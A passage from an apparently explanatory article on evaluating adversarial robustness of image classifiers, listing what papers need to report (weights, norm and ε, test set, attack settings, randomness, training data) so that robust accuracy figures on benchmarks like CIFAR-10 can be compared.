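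That figure is higher than the 73.71% in first place on the leaderboard, but the two aren't comparable because the attack is shorter, the test set is smaller, and the prediction for an image can depend on which other images accompany it. The 2.3-point gain is also within the range of the gains from MeanSparse and the neural ODE block, all of which disappeared under stronger attacks.

### What a paper needs to state

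For others to compare a robust accuracy with their own, a paper needs to give at least the following details:

- The exact weights, preferably by releasing them, and their accuracy on unaltered images. The two sets of figures for Mądry and colleagues' network show how easily similar networks can be confused.
- The norm, the exact ε and the valid pixel range. Even rounding 8/255 down to 0.031 can change a ranking.
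- The number of test images and how the experimenters chose them.
- The attack's code and version, as well as its loss, steps, step size, target classes and number of runs. For several runs or attacks, the paper should say whether an image counts as broken when any one of them succeeds.
- Any change to a standard test. A result from 40 steps without FAB should not appear under the name AutoAttack alone.
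- Any randomness in the classifier, and any dependence on other images in the batch.
- For a new kind of defence, the result of an attack designed for it, alongside the AutoAttack figure.

A comparison of training methods also needs to report each network's architecture and the amount of extra training data, since the leading CIFAR-10 network used 300 million synthetic images. Releasing the adversarial images is useful too, because others can then check and build on them.
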